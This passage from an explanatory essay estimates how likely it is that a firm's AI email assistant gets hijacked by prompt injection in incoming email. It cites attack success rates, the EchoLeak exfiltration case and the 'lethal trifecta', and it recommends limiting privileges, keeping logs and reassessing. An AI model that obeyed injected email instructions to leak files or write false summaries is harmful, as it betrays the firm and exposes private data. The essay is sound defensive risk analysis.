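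Confidence falls from the first row to the last because the evidence becomes less direct. For the second claim, the most relevant results in *BrowseSafe++* are for attacks meant to change something in an application, because such a change resembles sending an email more than a false answer does. These attacks succeeded on 7.90% of tasks against the most resistant agent and 91.41% against the least resistant. The rate for the firm's assistant could fall anywhere in that range, or outside it, because the tests used web content and the assistant has its own filters.

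The firm could try to calculate the chance of a theft using the number of hostile emails and the success rate of each. At first it can only guess at these. It might guess that between 2 and 200 injected emails reach the assistant in a year, and that each succeeds 0.5% to 8.5% of the time, the range across models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in the year is between 1% and almost 100%.

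That range is useless as a forecast, but the firm can use it to decide what to measure. If a search of last year's email suggests 10 to 20 injected messages a year, the range narrows to between 5% and 83%. If an adaptive test of the firm's own assistant then puts the success rate between 0.5% and 1%, the range narrows further, to between 5% and 18%. These inputs are invented, and a search would miss cleverly worded injections, but it still makes sense to count the attempts before testing the product.

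The result also needs checking against public reports. If 100,000 firms used similar assistants and each had a 5% chance of a theft per year, there would be about 5,000 thefts a year. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a criminal stealing a company's data through an injected email. For 5,000 thefts to produce no published case, the chance that any one theft is noticed, traced, reported and published would probably have to be below 0.06%, which is extremely low even though detection is poor. More likely, most hostile emails are weaker than the contestants' entries or target a different assistant. This is why the table has "very unlikely" despite the higher calculated range, and why the confidence is low.

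The firm could write that a skilled outsider could probably hijack the assistant, that someone will probably try, and that a theft in 2027 is very unlikely, though it has little evidence about the last two points. A range of 0.1% to 10% for the probability of theft would reflect that uncertainty better than a single figure such as 3%, which readers might mistake for a measurement.

The firm should restrict the assistant even if an attack is unlikely, because it has all three features of what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. David C recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't search the firm's files or send email in an employee's name, so the assistant shouldn't do either while handling a stranger's message unless an employee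 approves.

That rule makes theft through a sent email much less likely, and the firm can be more confident in this judgement because it no longer depends on guessing how many attackers there are. Data could still leave through a web request, as it did in EchoLeak, and a hijacked assistant could still write a false summary. Fogel warns that some attacks need only two of the three features.

David C also advises keeping detailed logs, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, and watching for failed attempts to use tools, since attackers often have to refine their method. Such logs would also make an absence of known incidents more informative for this firm.

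The firm should repeat the assessment when the vendor changes the model or gives the assistant new permissions, because either change could make its test results obsolete. If the vendor confirms that an outsider's email has compromised another customer, that would show that attackers can reach this product and profit from it. The firm should then suspend unsupervised sending, without waiting for the next review, while it searches its own logs for the same method.
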